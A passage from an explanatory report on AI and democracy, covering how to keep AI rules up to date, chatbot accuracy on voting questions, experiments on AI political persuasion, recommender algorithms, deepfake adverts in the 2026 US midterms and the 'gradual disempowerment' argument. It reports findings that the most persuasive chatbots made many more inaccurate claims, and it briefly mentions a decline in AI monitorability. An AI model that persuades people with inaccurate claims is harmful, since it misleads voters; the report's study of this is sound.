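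The commissioner can ask for a pause but cannot impose one. Even if the Welsh government agreed, a pause would do little to slow AI development, because companies could build data centres elsewhere. Like Anthropic's training delay, the pause makes more sense for a narrower purpose, in this case protecting the Welsh countryside.

### Keeping the rules up to date

Governments have other tools that may suit AI better. A review clause requires somebody to re-examine a law at set times. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless parliament renews it. A standing technical agency follows developments continuously, and parliament may let it amend detailed rules.

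Suppose a rule for testing AI models goes out of date at an unpredictable time. The invented figures below assume that passing a new law takes 18 months, and that an agency needs three months to consult people and change the rule.

| Arrangement | Average wait until somebody checks | Time to change the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every four years, then a new law | 24 months | 18 months | 42 months |
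| Review every year, then a new law | 6 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Expiry after two years, with an updated law ready in time | 12 months | None | 12 months |
| Agency that checks every month and can amend the rule | 2 weeks | 3 months | 3.5 months |

Reviewing the rule every year instead of every four years saves 18 months, but lawmaking would still take another 18 months even if review were continuous. Review clauses therefore work best when somebody can act on the findings quickly. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, both required the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and let it adjust the computing threshold for the most capable models without a new law.

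An expiry date puts more pressure on parliament than a review does, because the law lapses if parliament does nothing. Whether this is good depends on who gains if the law lapses. Companies could wait for a safety rule to lapse, which was the trouble with Jefferson's plan for all laws to expire. But if a government's power to track citizens with AI has an expiry date, the government has to persuade parliament that it still needs the power. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to powers that governments give themselves than to rules that protect the public.

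Sunset clauses do not guarantee that legislators will reconsider a law carefully when it is due to expire. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers under the Patriot Act and set 16 of the act's provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent.

An agency is the fastest of these tools, but it raises Dahl's worry about guardians. Parliament should therefore set the acceptable level of risk, leave only the measurement to the agency, and keep the right to cancel the agency's changes. For example, parliament might decide that no model may give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, while the agency updates the tests as models improve.

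Britain already has part of this arrangement in AISI, which reported the decline in monitorability while it was still under way. But AISI cannot make rules, so others have to act on its findings. An agency that could amend rules would be more useful, but companies and ministers would also have more reason to want it weakened. The Welsh commissioner's funding difficulties show that a government can weaken such a body without abolishing it, so parliament would have to protect the agency's budget as well as its legal powers.

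## What do present actors owe to democracy as AI spreads?

Looking after the democratic process for later citizens, as Thompson proposes, also means keeping it working now. The process needs at least four things that AI can affect: voters who can find out what they are voting on, a public debate in which they meet people who disagree with them, fair elections, and a government that depends on its citizens enough to listen to them between elections. Duties to protect elections and debate have firmer support, because the evidence on them is much better than the evidence on whether governments will keep depending on their citizens.

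### What chatbots tell voters

A chatbot can help a voter find her polling station, but it can also send her to the wrong place. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes tests in which Kevin Greene of Princeton University asked AI systems when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Most kinds of answer were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

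A chatbot's mistake about a deadline can keep someone from voting, even if many people's friends would answer less accurately. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults, or about 21 million people, had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one question about how to vote, between 1 million and 1.7 million would have received a wrong answer.

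AI probably reaches more voters through search engines, which now often put an AI summary above their results, than through deliberate use. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, cites a survey by an American political consultants' foundation. One in five voters surveyed planned to use AI to research a race, while about two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary. Campaigners have started competing to influence these answers. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a service that tracks AI answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them.

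The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Voters should therefore not rely on a chatbot to check whether a recording of a candidate is genuine.

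### Conversations that change minds

Chatbots can also argue for one side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges, but they averaged seven, over about nine minutes.

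The versions of the chatbot moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

The researchers then tested what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
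| Ten times as much computing in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 possible replies each time (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The last figure is surprising, because many people fear that AI will persuade voters by tailoring arguments to each of them. The models were more persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Choosing among possible replies also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a campaign would not need a frontier developer's help.

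The most persuasive models also made more mistakes. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. It would also make 22 claims per conversation rather than 5.6, so a voter would hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

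The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises experiments by Hause Lin, Rand and their colleagues, who tested chatbots on voters in real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who had initially opposed the candidate. Lin and colleagues repeated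 the experiment in Canada and Poland in 2025. In every country, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported the candidate on the right, despite instructions to stick to facts.

Opinions moved much further, by more than 10 points, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump. If so, AI persuasion may matter most in local elections and referendums, which also get less attention from journalists.

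The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) points out, and they had agreed to take part. In the published referees' reports on Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier draft of the study, one referee observed that people willing to chat with a bot may be unusually open to its arguments. The same referee noted that the researchers had not measured whether anybody acted differently. Another wondered whether readers might find the results mildly reassuring, because the chatbots were polite and fairly accurate compared with cable news.

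Later experiments partly address the point about behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters and some professional canvassers. The debaters helped to choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. But its advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to the debaters' message length and reply time, about 50 words and a minute and a half. It is also easier to persuade people to give to charity than to vote for a party they have always opposed.

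*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Both studies found little benefit from tailoring. Their results differ on whether conversation helps, and the British experiments probably deserve more weight there because they were much larger.

How much this matters in an election depends on how many people have such conversations. Suppose a campaign's chatbot raises support by 3 points among the people who talk to it, and 8% of voters do. Average support would rise by 0.24 points, and about 0.08 points would remain a month later. An effect this small could change the result only in a very close race, such as Florida in 2000, where 537 votes decided the state and with it the presidency. The effect would grow if people came to use chatbots for most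 of their news.

Public debate is meant to let people change their minds after hearing accurate evidence, so democracy isn't threatened when they do. The danger is greater if the evidence is false or if only one side can afford the most persuasive AI system.

### When a recommender works as intended

Recommender algorithms, the programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees next, affect far more people than persuasive chatbots do. Hedlund and Persson use them to show how AI might harm democracy even when it works as intended. Platforms can sell more advertising when people stay longer, so their algorithms learn to show people what they already like. Someone who is sceptical of vaccines, for example, may get search results that discourage vaccination. These results suit her but make it harder for her town to agree on how to stop an outbreak. Hedlund and Persson fear that people who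 rarely meet opposing views will become less tolerant and find it harder to debate with others.

The evidence is less clear than this argument suggests. Around the 2020 American election, a team led by Andrew Guess worked with Meta to give thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of one chosen by the algorithm. The team found that after three months these users had spent less time on the platforms but were no less polarised.

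Switching off an algorithm may not undo its effects. A team led by Germain Gauthier reported in *Nature* in 2026 that X users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some issues, while those who switched the other way did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after switching it off. In another experiment, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's X feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms made people feel about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale.

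Together, these experiments give little support to the idea that algorithms trap people with those who agree with them, but they show that a platform can unintentionally shift its users' politics. None lasted more than a few months, so they cannot show how a decade of such feeds would affect a country.

Hedlund and Persson doubt that a programmer who writes one small part of a recommender could foresee such effects, but they think AI experts could do so as a profession if they shared what they know. They also compare Twitter (now X) with Facebook. Twitter commissioned a study of its own algorithm and published the finding that the algorithm amplified the political right more than the left. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook manager, testified in 2021 that Facebook knew of the harm its algorithms did and misled the public about it. Both companies' algorithms may have been harmful, but by publishing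 the study Twitter enabled others to look for a remedy.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

The American midterms were the first large test of AI in elections since these experiments. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, according to Xinhua. The project had found only $50,000 worth in the 2024 campaign. Both figures are probably too low, because AI-generated adverts are hard to detect. One AI-generated advert showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America".

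Republicans and their supporters used AI more in their adverts. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project had found only 33 adverts made with the help of AI. Conservative or Republican groups sponsored 70% of them and liberal or Democratic groups 18%, according to the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. Just under half carried a notice that AI had been used.

The adverts do not seem to have worked well. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republicans suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, one of the candidates shown most often in deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people), won a Senate seat in Texas for the Democrats. This is evidence that such adverts do not decide elections by themselves, but they may still have had some effect. Talarico might have won by more without them, and the Republicans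 were losing for other reasons too.

The evidence from the midterms also mainly concerns one-way adverts, which the experiments suggest are less persuasive than conversation. Vargiu and Nai estimate that ordinary political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, so a much larger effect from AI adverts would have been surprising. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

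Foreign governments used AI as well. Ahmed reports that in October OpenAI announced it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Nobody knows how many readers believed the stories.

### Governments that need their citizens less

Even with honest elections, voters will have less power if the government no longer needs them for anything but their votes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could cause this slowly, without an AI rebellion or a military coup.

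They begin with the reasons governments listen to people now. Elections are the obvious one, but governments also need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and the army. This need has historically encouraged states to educate people and extend their rights. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this dependence in three ways:

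1. If AI does most of the work, the state can live on taxes from AI companies' profits instead of from people's wages.
2. If machines do the work of soldiers and police officers, fewer people are in a position to refuse an order, and AI surveillance can help a government stop protests before they grow.
3. If AI drafts and interprets the law, people may no longer understand it well enough to use it against the state.

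Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending and 20% from the profits of AI companies. If a tenth of workers strike for a year and their share of the revenue disappears, the government loses 8% of its income. If the proportions are reversed, it loses only 2%. The strikers have the same number of votes in both cases, but ministers have less reason to negotiate with them in the second.

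Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their people. Many oil-rich countries are autocracies. Norway, however, remained one of the world's most democratic countries after it found oil, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. If Norway's experience is a good guide, established democracies have less to fear than countries where democracy is new or weak.

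Another objection is that people can be influential without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments listen to them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but fear they would matter less if politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. A loss of tax revenue would not be enough to cause this. Parliaments would also have to stop checking the advice, and they can still choose to keep checking it.

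Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may struggle to stop the change even if they notice it, because the pressures behind it reinforce each other. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that money on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes the replacement harder to restrict. This is a reason to act early, while people still have wages and votes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. AI models have continued to improve quickly, but for Kulveit and colleagues' argument to hold, AI would also have to replace most workers, officials and soldiers without a war, shortage or political revolt halting the process. No country has yet become less democratic in the way they describe, so their argument remains a forecast based on how states have behaved in the past.

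### What the evidence already supports

Developers have the clearest duties, because outsiders have measured several of the faults and developers can correct them. They should test what their models say about voting in every language they offer, and direct people to the official source for dates and places. They should also measure how persuasive a new model is before they release it, and check whether training that makes it more persuasive also makes it less accurate. If it does, they should fix the problem or not release that version. OpenAI's action against the Iranian operation shows that a developer can also watch for organised deception. A frontier developer cannot control small models that people run on their own computers, so it is not responsible for stopping all AI persuasion.

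Platforms' main duty is to find out what their algorithms do. The best experiments needed either a platform's cooperation or a way to work around the platform, and their results differed too much for any company to assume its own algorithm is harmless. Platforms should therefore run long experiments, let independent researchers check them, and publish the results whatever they show. Offering a chronological feed is worthwhile because it gives people a choice, but on present evidence it will do little to reduce polarisation.

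What political parties owe voters hardly depends on whether deepfakes work. A party that invents footage of an opponent praising terrorists is trying to deceive voters, even if none of them believe it. Parties should not make a real person appear to say things they never said, except in satire that nobody could mistake for a recording. They should also say when AI has produced a realistic scene. Campaigns that use chatbots to canvass voters should say so at the start of each conversation.

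Governments can turn some of these duties into law. At least 29 American states had prohibited or restricted AI in campaign adverts, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). When there were 28 such state laws, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that most required disclosure rather than imposing a ban. People are entitled to know when an advert uses AI, but disclosure may not protect them from being persuaded. In an experiment with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that people were just as persuaded when they knew AI had written a message.

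Governments should probably give more attention to the officials who run elections. Bode and Groome report that these officials and AI companies communicate little, and that even officials who have AI tools often lack the time and skill to use them well. A government could pay for help using these tools and make sure every office has a contact at each large developer for when a chatbot gives out the wrong polling date, and neither measure would restrict what anyone may say.

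Journalists should verify that a contributor exists before publishing their work, since the Iranian operation succeeded where editors had not checked. When they report on a deepfake, they should also say how many people saw it before the coverage began, to avoid frightening readers about a video that had 200 views.

Voters can do the least about AI, so they have the smallest share of the responsibility. They should check voting dates with the election office and hesitate before sharing a shocking video. They cannot be expected to identify a good deepfake by looking at it, because most chatbots cannot do it either.

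### Duties that rest on forecasts

Nobody has yet seen a government lose interest in its citizens because of AI, so any duty to prevent this has to rest on a forecast. A forecast can justify a precaution that is cheap, reversible, and useful even if the forecast is wrong. For example, governments could publish each year how much of their revenue comes from people's work and how many decisions about citizens no official has reviewed. This would cost little and would show whether the state's dependence on its citizens, which Kulveit and colleagues describe, is weakening. Keeping enough trained officials to run the tax office without AI would cost more, but it would also be useful if the AI system failed or its supplier raised prices.

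The case is stronger for keeping people in the police and military units that could be used against the public. If AI took over these units, a government would no longer need anyone's consent to ignore an election result. It would then be too late for voters to restore the safeguard. If a legislature acts on this forecast and turns out to be mistaken, it will have spent some money on salaries it didn't need to pay.

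Banning AI from most offices to preserve citizens' bargaining power would be much harder to justify, because it would deny people faster and possibly better services to guard against a danger that may never appear. The case for stronger measures would improve if the annual figures showed a government coming to depend much less on its people. Governments might then tax AI profits and pay part of the proceeds directly to citizens, although this would protect people's incomes better than their influence.

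Forecasts also support some duties for developers and political parties. Persuasive chatbots have had little visible effect on elections so far, partly because few people discuss politics with them. If many people start to, a developer could swing a close election by making its model slightly favour one side. Developers should therefore let outsiders test their models for political bias now, while the stakes are lower. Parties could agree before the next campaign not to use chatbots that pretend to be ordinary voters, since agreement is more likely before any party has benefited from them.

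### When fear does the damage

Carrying out these duties could do harm if it persuades people that elections are already worthless. In a March 2026 Marist poll reported by FiftyPlusOne, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. People were similarly alarmed in 2024, when sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, but PolitiFact concluded that it had not been "the AI election". Someone who hears every two years that voters can't believe what they see may stop believing accurate reports as well. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) describes experts' concern about this.

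There is some evidence that warning people about deepfakes makes them more likely to disbelieve genuine videos, but no better at recognising fakes. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found this in experiments published in 2022, in which they warned people before showing them political videos. This distrust also helps dishonest politicians, who can dismiss a real recording as AI. Because a general warning such as "beware of deepfakes" gives people a reason to doubt everything, warnings should be specific and give people something to check, such as "This recording of the governor is fake, and here is the original."

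Fear can also lead to censorship. In 2024 California banned the distribution of certain deceptive AI content about candidates close to an election. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris advert using an imitation of her voice, challenged the law, and in 2025 a federal judge struck it down as a violation of free speech. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court went further and annulled the first round of a presidential election, partly because of undisclosed use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. The court may have been right that the campaign broke the law, but nobody has shown how many votes this changed, and the ruling cancelled millions of people's votes.

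These cases are a good argument against broad powers, but not against every rule. A law against telling people the wrong election date protects the vote itself, and officials can easily prove such a statement false. Banning "misleading" political content, however, requires somebody to decide which political claims are misleading, and governments have an obvious interest in that decision. Legislators should therefore keep prohibitions narrow, leave decisions about them to independent courts, and rely on disclosure and correction for the rest. Before cancelling an election, a court should require evidence that interference took place and that it could have changed the result.

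Governments and researchers can also reduce unjustified fear by reporting when they find little or no evidence of harm. After each election, an independent body could publish how many deepfakes it detected, how many people saw them, and whether there was any sign that they affected the result. If they made little difference, as seems likely for the adverts of 2026, that finding should get as much publicity as the warnings did.
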